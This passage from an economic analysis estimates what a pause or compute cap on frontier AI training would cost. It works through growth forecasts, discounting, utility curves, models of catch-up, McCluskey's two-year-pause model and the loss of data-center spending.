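The formula treats GDP as constant, although the economy also grows without AI. If GDP without AI rises 2 percent a year and the gain takes ten years, the total loss is about 12 percent larger than the formula gives. Discounting, which counts a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar today, reduces this increase, and a discount rate of 2 percent cancels it exactly.

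If AI instead raises the growth rate permanently, the gap never closes, and without discounting the total has no limit. With discounting, the cost of a one-year delay is:

total loss = today's GDP × excess growth / (discount rate − growth with AI)

If growth is 3 percent instead of 2 and the discount rate is 5 percent, the total loss is half a year's GDP, because 1 / (5 − 3) = 0.5. With a discount rate of 4 percent, the loss is a full year's GDP, and with 3.5 percent it is two years'. Lowering the discount rate by half a point can thus double the loss, and economists have no market price or experiment they can use to determine the right rate over such long periods.

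### What the forecasts imply in dollars

The table applies four forecasts to an American GDP of $32.2 trillion, the level implied by the debt figures in Rosenberg and Rainey's *National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP* (2026). The first two rows spread a one-time gain evenly over ten years. All amounts are in today's prices.

| Forecast | Loss in year 1 | Loss in year 10 | Total, without discounting |
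|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain of 1% (about Acemoglu's) | $33 billion | $39 billion | $0.32 trillion at today's GDP |
| One-time gain of 15% (about Goldman Sachs's) | $490 billion | $590 billion | $4.8 trillion at today's GDP |
| Growth of 3% instead of 2%, permanently | $320 billion | $420 billion | no limit |
| Growth of 30% instead of 3% | $8.6 trillion | $92 trillion | no limit |

On Acemoglu's forecast, a one-year delay would cost a total of about 1 percent of one year's GDP, or roughly $940 per American, spread over ten years at $94 a year. His upper bound of 1.56 percent would raise the total to $500 billion. An annual loss this small could not be detected in official statistics. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised its estimate of quarterly growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent at an annual rate. That revision raised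 GDP by about 0.2 percent, twice as much as a year's delay would cost in any one year.

With a 15 percent gain, a one-year delay loses the economy about 1.5 percent of GDP in each of ten years. This is comparable to a mild recession that lasts a decade, though people wouldn't experience it as one because output would still be rising. Discounting would reduce this cost, because Goldman Sachs's ten years begin only after wide adoption. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a loss 15 years from now counts for a little over half as much as the same loss today.

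Delaying the 15 percent gain by a year costs more in each of the first ten years than delaying a permanent rise in growth from 2 to 3 percent. The first loss ends after year ten, but the second continues, becoming larger in total after about 14 years and reaching $11.7 trillion after 25.

Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect growth about half a percentage point above most other projections. If AI accounts for that difference, a one-year delay would cost about $160 billion a year at today's GDP for as long as the faster growth lasted.

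Sytsma's estimate for RAND can be used to check the method. His "Agent World" has 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points of excess growth. Losing that much in each of 20 years adds up to 52 to 76 percent of one year's GDP, and his own figure of roughly 60 percent falls within that range.

These are losses for the United States alone. World output is more than three times as large, so the global loss would be too if AI brought the same percentage gains everywhere.

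### When growth is faster than the discount rate

GATE's 30 percent forecast is for annual growth in world output, which grows about 3 percent a year without AI. With a one-year delay, the economy grows 3 percent in the first year and 30 percent a year afterward. Output at every later date is then 1.03/1.30, or about 79 percent, of what it would have been, a loss of about 21 percent. By year ten, output without the delay would be 13.8 times today's level, so that year's loss would be about 2.9 times today's GDP.

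Discounting barely reduces the total loss, because the losses grow much faster than any ordinary discount rate shrinks them. The table gives the total cost of a one-year delay as a multiple of today's GDP.

| Years counted | No discounting | Discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 170 | 76 |

Extending the period from 10 to 20 years raises the undiscounted total fifteenfold. So the estimated cost of a pause under explosive growth depends mostly on how many years are counted, and a figure in trillions is meaningless without that number.

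Explosive growth must eventually slow down, and the gain from AI is then a very large one-time gain. Suppose growth runs at 30 percent for ten years and then returns to 3 percent. Output ends up 10.3 times as high as it would have been without AI, so G is 9.3 and a one-year delay costs 9.3 years of no-AI GDP. If 30 percent growth instead continued until output had risen a hundredfold, the limit that Erdil and Besiroglu derived from the supply of land, the delay would cost nearly 60 years of no-AI GDP. In both cases the delayed economy would reach the same level of output one year later, so nobody would end up permanently poorer. The loss is enormous because a year at the final level is worth so much.

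The total also becomes finite if the discount rate rises with growth. Economists who evaluate public projects often use the Ramsey rule, which *Re-evaluating Investment Risk & Return* states as:

discount rate = ρ + η × growth of consumption per person

This is the simple formula for interest rates again, with ρ for impatience and η for how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and η is 1, an economy growing 30 percent a year should use a discount rate of 31 percent. The formula for a permanent rise in growth then gives a total of 27 times today's GDP (27 / (31 − 30)), ignoring population growth. This total is approximate, because the Ramsey rule assumes small changes and a fifth of output is a large one. But someone who applies a fixed 5 percent rate to every forecast implicitly assumes that an extra dollar will matter nearly as much to people who are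 14 times as rich.

### Three scenarios and a set of weights

Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios avoid most of these problems because they end in 2030. Each gives GDP at the start of 2030 and its growth over the previous twelve months, which is enough to calculate what GDP would be if the gains had come a year later.

In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32.4 percent above the no-AI path and has grown 15.4 percent in a year, compared with 2 percent without AI. The growth rates are logarithmic, so the ratio of GDP to the no-AI path a year earlier was 1.324 × e^(−0.134), or 1.158. A one-year delay therefore costs 16.6 percent of no-AI GDP in 2030.

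| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path, on time | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP above the no-AI path, a year late | 1.2% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Loss in 2030 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 16.6% |
| Loss in 2030, in dollars | $0.14 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $5.7 trillion |

In the extreme scenario, a year's delay removes more than half of the gain AI would have brought by 2030, because more than half of that gain arrives in the last twelve months. In the modest scenario, the delay removes only a quarter.

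Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. As an illustration only, suppose the modest one has a probability of 70 percent, the substantial one 25 percent and the extreme one 5 percent. The expected loss in 2030 is then:

0.70 × 0.4% + 0.25 × 3.6% + 0.05 × 16.6% ≈ 2.0%

The expected loss is about $700 billion. The extreme scenario contributes two-fifths of it, although its probability is only one in twenty. The modest scenario, by far the most likely, contributes about a seventh. Someone who considered only the most likely outcome would estimate the loss at 0.4 percent, a fifth of the expected value.

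The expected loss is also very sensitive to the probability of the extreme scenario. Each percentage point of probability moved from the modest to the extreme scenario adds 0.16 points to the loss. The expected loss is 2.0 percent if the extreme scenario has a 5 percent chance, but 1.2 percent if it has no chance and 2.8 percent if it has a 10 percent chance. Few people can say with confidence whether the chance is 5 or 10 percent, so even someone who accepts the model should treat the expected loss as uncertain by at least 0.8 points.

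### Why averaging the growth rates gives the wrong answer

The cost of delay can be estimated by averaging the forecasts into a single growth rate and calculating the loss from that. For the three scenarios in 2030, this method is nearly accurate, giving an expected loss of 1.9 percent instead of 2.0, but over longer periods its error is large.

Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that AI adds nothing and the economy grows 2 percent a year, and a 5 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent a year. The average growth rate is 3.4 percent. The table compares the expected loss from a one-year delay with the loss in an economy that is certain to grow 3.4 percent a year, both as a share of today's GDP.

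| Year | Expected loss | Loss if the growth rates are averaged first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 15% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 205% | 2.6% |

By year 20, the shortcut understates the loss nearly eightyfold because growth compounds. Twenty years of 30 percent growth multiply output by 190, and even 5 percent of a loss on that scale is twice today's GDP. An economy that grows 3.4 percent a year does not quite double in that time, and it resembles neither of the two possible futures.

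The right order is to calculate the loss in each possible future and then average the losses. This is also a reason to be careful with surveys that report only a median growth forecast. A median ignores how extreme the highest forecasts are, and the expected dollar loss depends most on those forecasts. However, over a long enough period, the expected loss depends almost entirely on a scenario that most economists consider very unlikely, and on its probability, which nobody knows how to estimate.

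### Clancy's trillion dollars

Clancy worked in the opposite direction, starting from a small change in growth. He asked what it would be worth if American income per person grew 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent for one year. Income per person is about $90,000, so an extra 0.1 percent is $90 per person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $30.6 billion in the first year.

Growth then returns to 2 percent, but Clancy assumes that the gain lasts, because new technologies build on older ones. The average American is about 40 and might retire at 65, so Clancy counts 25 years of the extra $90, for a total of $765 billion.

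Clancy adds the value of longer lives. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year for several decades. If progress runs 5 percent faster for one year, life expectancy rises by an extra 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. He values a year of life at $282,000, the low end of the US health department's range, which goes up to $1.5 million. At that value, 1.8 days are worth $1,410 per person, or $479 billion for the country. The gains in income and health together come to about $1.2 trillion.

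The rough version leaves out discounting, population change and people not yet born. Clancy built a fuller model that includes them, and on its default settings it gives the same $1.2 trillion. According to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), that model follows the economy for 300 years and measures the benefit as the amount of cash today that would make people equally well off. The matching results support the arithmetic, but both versions assume that the gain lasts.

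Clancy's figure therefore fits a pause only if AI raises the growth rate itself. A one-year delay of Acemoglu's gain costs almost the same $90 a person each year, but that loss ends after ten years, so the total is about $300 billion instead of $765 billion. For a permanent rise in growth, Clancy's method gives a conservative estimate. Multiplying his income figure by ten, to represent a full percentage point of growth, gives $7.65 trillion, compared with the $11.7 trillion over 25 years calculated above for a permanent rise from 2 to 3 percent. Most of the difference arises because he holds the yearly loss fixed while the economy grows.

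Clancy's health calculation suggests that lost output could be the smaller part of the cost. Suppose AI doubled the pace at which life expectancy rises, from 0.1 to 0.2 years per year. By his method, a one-year delay would mean every American loses 0.1 years of life, worth $9.6 trillion in total. That is twice the output lost by delaying a 15 percent gain. There is no good evidence yet that AI will double the pace, and clinical trials may prevent it. GDP would include almost none of the health loss, because it measures spending on medicine, not the years of life people gain from it.

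### Why dollars overstate the gap between forecasts

An extra $1,000 matters more to someone who earns $20,000 than to someone who earns $500,000, but adding up dollars counts it the same for both. The people who would lose the most dollars from a delay, those in an economy growing 30 percent a year, would also be best able to afford the loss.

Economists represent the declining value of income with a utility function, which converts a person's consumption into a measure of well-being. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares two common types:

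logarithmic utility = 6 + ln(c)

more curved utility = 7 − 1/c

Here c is consumption as a multiple of what the average American consumes today. Jones sets the constants so that both functions equal 6 today, which means a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. This matches estimates of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for consumption.

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, about 0.7, however rich people are. With the more curved function, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and utility can never rise above 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore make life only a sixth better than it is now. Houlden (2024), a summary of *The AI Dilemma* for non-economists, gives a ceiling of 6.5 for a still more curved version.

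The next table returns to the losses in year ten. Its last two rows show how large a cut in today's total income would reduce well-being as much as those losses would, assuming a constant population, equal sharing, and consumption that rises in step with output.

| Loss in year 10 | One-time gain of 1% | One-time gain of 15% | Growth of 30% | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In dollars | $0.039 trillion | $0.59 trillion | $92 trillion | 2,300 |
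| Logarithmic utility | $0.032 trillion | $0.42 trillion | $6.6 trillion | 210 |
| More curved utility | $0.026 trillion | $0.30 trillion | $0.60 trillion | 23 |

In dollars, the loss under explosive growth is about 2,300 times the loss under Acemoglu's forecast. The ratio falls to 210 with logarithmic utility and to 23 with the more curved function. By year ten, people in the delayed economy would be 11 times as rich as today, so being 14 times as rich instead would add little to their utility under the more curved function.

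The more curved function also makes the total finite, even if future years are not discounted and 30 percent growth never ends. Valued at what a dollar is worth to people today, the losses over all future years come to about $0.3 trillion for the 1 percent gain, $3.8 trillion for the 15 percent gain and $28 trillion for explosive growth. Most of the $28 trillion falls in the first few years, when people are not yet rich, so the choice of horizon matters very little, although it dominates the dollar total.

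Logarithmic utility also makes averaging growth rates a reasonable shortcut. The yearly loss in utility is close to the excess growth rate, so a 5 percent chance of 30 percent growth counts for about one-twentieth as much as certain 30 percent growth, in both year 1 and year 20, and the unlikely extreme no longer dominates the estimate.

Jones does not establish which function describes people correctly, and macroeconomists use both. The choice affects the answer about as much as many disagreements about AI do. A person who accepts the 30 percent forecast and the more curved function should be less troubled by a year's delay than they would be from the dollar figures alone, though $28 trillion is still almost a year of American output.

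Equal sharing is the least realistic assumption in these calculations. Extra income improves well-being far more in the poorest countries than in the United States, so the loss of well-being from a delay would be larger than the table's estimate if AI's gains reached poor people quickly, and smaller if they went mainly to people who are already rich. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, total labor income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Nearly all of the extra GDP goes to the owners of capital, while the total pay of office and professional workers is 31 percent lower. Many of those workers would gain from a year's delay, even though the whole economy would lose trillions of dollars.

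Jones points out that the declining value of income does not apply to gains in life expectancy, because an additional year of life is worth at least as much to a rich person as to a poor one. If AI's main benefit turned out to be medical, the more curved utility function would not make the loss from a delay look small.

### An older argument about delay

Before any of these forecasts, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that delaying technology has a vast opportunity cost, the value of what people give up by waiting. Bostrom considered a future in which humanity settles the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He estimated that it has about 10^13 stars, each able to support about 10^10 people. By his most conservative estimate, more than ten trillion potential human lives are lost for every second of delay.

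Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed for someone who wants to maximize the total number of worthwhile lives, even though this argument seems to favor the greatest possible speed. Galaxies last billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so such a person should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

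His argument takes the horizon problem to its limit. If the final level of output lasts for a billion years, a one-year delay loses one year at that level, an immense amount but only a billionth of the total. Even that loss depends on how the future ends. Forethought's paper notes that an advance in progress adds a year at the final level only if the end comes at a fixed date, such as the death of the sun. If progress itself causes the end, for instance through a weapon that someone will eventually invent, then speeding up progress by a year also brings the end a year closer. A year's delay would then postpone the end too, and humanity would gain a year at today's level without losing one at the final level.

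Bostrom made an exception for people who care only about those alive now and those who will exist anyway. They cannot treat a delay as a small loss, because many of the people they care about would die before it ended. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) analyzes this view and notes that about 170,000 people die every day. Under most of his assumptions about the initial danger and the pace of safety research, the best delay is less than ten years, and when the initial danger is low, it is usually zero.

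## How much of the growth a pause or cap would really postpone

A one-year pause in training would probably not delay AI's effect on output by exactly one year. Firms would go on adopting the models they already have, and developers would keep improving those models and might recover some of the lost time once training resumed, all of which would shorten the delay. But if strict regulation followed the pause, or investors lost interest in AI, output could end up more than a year behind.

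### From the length of a pause to a delay in output

The delay depends on three quantities: the share of AI's future gains that needs models nobody has trained yet, the pace at which AI keeps improving during the pause, and the share of the lost ground that developers regain afterward. In the simplest case they multiply:

delay in output = length of the pause × share that needs new models × (1 − pace during the pause) × (1 − ground regained)

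Suppose AI improves at a fifth of its normal pace during a one-year pause, so it is 0.8 years behind when the pause ends. If developers then make up a quarter of that delay, AI remains 0.6 years behind. If 60 percent of the future gains need new models and the rest are not delayed, the average gain arrives 0.36 years late, or a little over four months.

The table shows how other inputs change the result for the same one-year pause. The last column applies each delay to a one-time gain of 15 percent, which is about what Goldman Sachs forecasts. If the whole gain came a full year late, the loss would be $4.8 trillion. A negative number for ground regained means AI falls further behind after the pause.

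| Share that needs new models | Pace during the pause | Ground regained | Delay in output | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.5 weeks | $0.6 trillion |
| 60% | 20% | 25% | 4 months | $1.7 trillion |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 11 months | $4.3 trillion |
| 90% | 0% | −50% | 16 months | $6.5 trillion |

The inputs are illustrative, and the formula ignores the extra output lost while developers catch up. Even so, estimates of the same pause's cost differ about tenfold across inputs that seem plausible.

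### How much growth needs new models

According to Guthmann, if frontier training stopped, people could still fine-tune existing models (train them a little further for a particular job), improve the software around them, run data centers more efficiently, and reorganize companies to make better use of AI.

The three main inputs in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios allow a rough estimate of how much growth that leaves. Suppose a pause froze the share of tasks AI affects at its mid-2026 level of 14 percent, and the gain per instance at its starting level, while adoption kept rising as each scenario assumes. The table compares the product of the three inputs with and without this freeze, using a starting gain of 0.30 for the modest scenario and 0.45 for the other two.

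| Product of the three inputs | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 2030, if only adoption rises | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| 2030, full scenario | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| Share of the increase that needs better AI | 46% | 60% | 87% |

Better AI accounts for less than half of the increase in the modest scenario but almost all of it in the extreme one. Even so, if firms adopted today's models as quickly as in the extreme scenario, the product would be three times what the modest scenario reaches with better models.

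The calculation could be wrong in either direction. The 14 percent figure is based on what people already use Claude for. Current models can probably do more than that, so the figure may overstate the need for new ones. But firms adopt AI faster when it improves, so adoption might stall during a pause.

The modest and explosive views of growth from AI therefore also imply different losses from a pause. For example, an insurer might be reorganizing its claims department around the models of 2026 and not finish until 2031. If a pause delays a better model from 2028 to 2029, the insurer loses nothing, because it wouldn't be ready to use the model in either year. If most firms are in this position, a pause reduces output only if it outlasts their backlog of changes, or if a better model would have sped up the reorganization. On Acemoglu's forecast, which mostly concerns tools that already exist,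 the loss could be close to zero.

If research feedback drives growth, there is no such backlog. Each model helps researchers build the next one and make discoveries in other fields, so a pause in training also postpones everything later models would have contributed. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues agreed that AI could raise growth most by speeding up research and development, so the largest possible gains are also the most exposed to a pause.

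A one-year pause would cost about $40 billion in total if AI brings a one-time gain of 1 percent, using the inputs in the first row of the earlier table. If AI brings growth of 30 percent a year, the inputs in the third row imply that the pause would leave the world economy about 19 percent smaller than it would have been without the pause, for as long as the fast growth lasted.

### What continues under a limit

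*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a limit that slows the growth of computing power without stopping it. The paper assumes that the length of the tasks AI can complete depends on computing power and algorithms. Researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the limit slows algorithmic progress too. In this model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of task length. Task length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and would then double every 262 days.

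Each year that a cap like this lasts puts AI another half a year behind where it would otherwise have been. After four years, it would be two years behind. The model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own progress through software alone. If it could, a limit on computing power would probably slow progress less.

A cap on research could even raise output at first. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its computing power for research on new capabilities and 19 percent to serve customers. They propose cutting research to 19 percent and raising the share for customers to 51 percent. If a shortage of computing power limits customers' use of AI, they would gain immediately, while the losses from slower research would come later.

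### The six-week delay at Anthropic

Anthropic's current small pause shows how much progress can continue during one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company would delay pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development in general "infeasible and undesirable".

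Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining hardly changes when powerful AI arrives, though it may substantially affect the company's position in the race. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modeled the delay in December. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. But the delay might also be smaller if, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered, Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway.

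The estimate suggests that very little output will be lost. If every future gain from AI came two and a half days late, the total loss would be about $33 billion for a one-time gain of 15 percent and $2 billion for a gain of 1 percent. But Lifland's group estimated when dangerous abilities will arrive, not when customers will get a better product. Anthropic's customers may have to wait the full six weeks for its next model, though they can buy a competitor's in the meantime. The 2 to 3 days also can't be scaled up to a year-long pause of the whole industry, because that would leave customers without a competitor's new model to buy and might restrict research as well.

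Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months if the wait applied to every improvement from January 2027. The 14-day version that Anthropic is trying would delay the same milestone by about four weeks if the company kept it up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Research slows only a little because companies can continue it with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

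The length of a limit is a poor guide to its effect. A 14-day wait postpones more than a six-week delay in pretraining because the wait applies to each new AI model, while the pretraining delay happens once. All these estimates come from a single model with wide uncertainty, so the ranking of the limits is more reliable than the number of days.

### Whether AI catches up afterward

Because computing power can keep growing during a pause, a developer might skip the model it would have trained in that time and go straight to the next one. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for such rapid catch-up. First, the limit must end suddenly or developers must evade it. Second, progress must be able to return to roughly where it would have been. A cap that governments relax over several years would not meet the first condition. The second would not be met if building each model requires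 lessons that come only from training and using the previous one.

Catching up after a pause reduces the growth lost, but it also reduces the time gained for safety work. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause that comes too early and ends before the most dangerous period begins may not lengthen that period and may even shorten it. A cap that rises at an adjustable rate would avoid the sudden restart at the end of a pause.

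AI might also never catch up. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that rapid progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive after a pause, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive AI forward. This is speculative, and the risk depends a good deal on the kind of limit. A total ban on advanced AI could well scare investors away, but a cap that still lets companies sell AI services would leave them with revenue and a reason to keep buying chips.

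*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) suggests that slower research might delay overall US progress only a little, if at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might prevent such setbacks. This is a reasonable argument for a mild cap, since progress would be interrupted without one too. But avoiding a few months of setbacks would make up for only part of the time lost to a year-long pause.

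### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

Peter McCluskey, the investor who expects robots to do general-purpose work by about 2030, has made one of the few direct estimates of how a pause would affect the economy. He published it on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in May 2026, partly because he was concerned about his own investments and partly to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause.

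In McCluskey's main case, an international agency imposes drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028, restricting data centers above a threshold that roughly matches the best AI released in 2026. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI's abilities improve at a fifth of their unregulated pace. Cheaper computing power leads people to use existing models more, which offsets part of the loss. After the pause, regulation holds progress to half its unregulated pace. Without a pause, GDP growth would rise gradually to 30 percent a year by 2040, a path McCluskey describes as mainly a guess at what markets would predict in 2028.

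AI revenue in 2028 would be $604 billion lower with the pause than without it, and the gap would then widen. The last column of the table, calculated from his figures, shows how many years earlier AI revenue would have reached the same level without the pause.

| Year | Revenue without a pause | Revenue with the pause | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $1.5 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 1.0 |
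| 2030 | $3.8 trillion | $1.7 trillion | 1.8 |
| 2035 | $32 trillion | $7.4 trillion | 3.5 |
| 2040 | $201 trillion | $26 trillion | 5.5 |

AI is 1.8 years behind in 2030, close to the length of the two-year pause, and 5.5 years behind in 2040. About two-thirds of the final delay therefore builds up after 2030, when training is legal again but regulation still slows it. Most of the lost growth comes from this permanent slowdown rather than from the pause itself.

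McCluskey also varied how much of AI's near-term value depends on new frontier training. He reports the effect on share prices right after the pause begins, for the S&P 500 and for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle.

| Share of near-term value that needs new training | 25% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −22.2% | −27.8% | −31.2% |
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | −26.3% | −34.1% | −38.9% |

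Raising the dependence from 25 to 80 percent makes the fall in the S&P 500 only 1.4 times as large. The length of the pause matters even less. The index falls 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year one, partly because McCluskey assumes investors overreact at first. In his main case, the index is down 17.6 percent after a year, and shares of companies outside AI have almost completely recovered.

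This is one investor's model, and he calls some of its assumptions fairly arbitrary. He assumes that the pause barely slows robotics because current AI is already nearly good enough for it. But training robots also takes computing power, so limits on large data centers could slow robotics more than he expects and reduce output further. The figures for later years are even harder to take literally. The model implies that AI companies would lose about $840 trillion of market value, more than eleven times the value he assumes for the whole S&P 500 before the pause.

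Lost revenue is also a poor measure of lost GDP. Suppose a chip maker sells $40 of chips to a cloud company, which rents out the computing power for $70 to a developer, which sells AI answers for $100. Their revenues add up to $210, but GDP counts only the $100 final product. Customers who can't buy better AI will also spend some of the money on other things. But a tool can be worth far more to a business than its price, so lost output could exceed lost revenue. Share prices are an even worse guide, because they reflect interest rates, fear, and the profits investors expect over decades.

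Forecasts from larger institutions bear on the question only indirectly. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that AI able to perform every human task could bring explosive growth, but it leaves such AI largely outside its analysis and concentrates on specialized systems. It therefore doesn't estimate how much growth would be lost by delaying the models that a pause would mainly target. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* projects that by 2060 the GDP of the G7 countries could be 8 percent higher if AI brings a breakthrough and 4 percent lower if it disappoints. That 12-point gap is the difference between two ways AI could turn out, so on these figures a temporary pause would reduce GDP by much less, unless it turned the breakthrough into a disappointment.

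### The immediate fall in data-center spending

A pause would also reduce GDP long before the economy lost any productivity gains from AI, because data center construction counts toward GDP. If companies cancel data centers since they can no longer train new models, GDP falls that year.

Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, estimated in November 2026 that a pullback in AI investment could take about 0.3 percentage points off US GDP growth. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that the firm considers a recession unlikely if demand for AI services holds up, partly because much of the equipment is imported. Taiwan and South Korea, which supply it, would probably suffer more.

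The firm was describing a retreat by investors, and a government pause could cause a sharper one. Even 0.3 percent of American GDP is about $97 billion. That is three times the first-year loss from delaying a 1 percent one-time gain by a year, and a fifth of the loss from delaying a 15 percent gain. If the 1 percent forecast is right, most of the first-year damage would come from canceled construction. That loss should fade as builders, engineers and power supplies move to other projects, while the loss from postponed productivity lasts until AI catches up.
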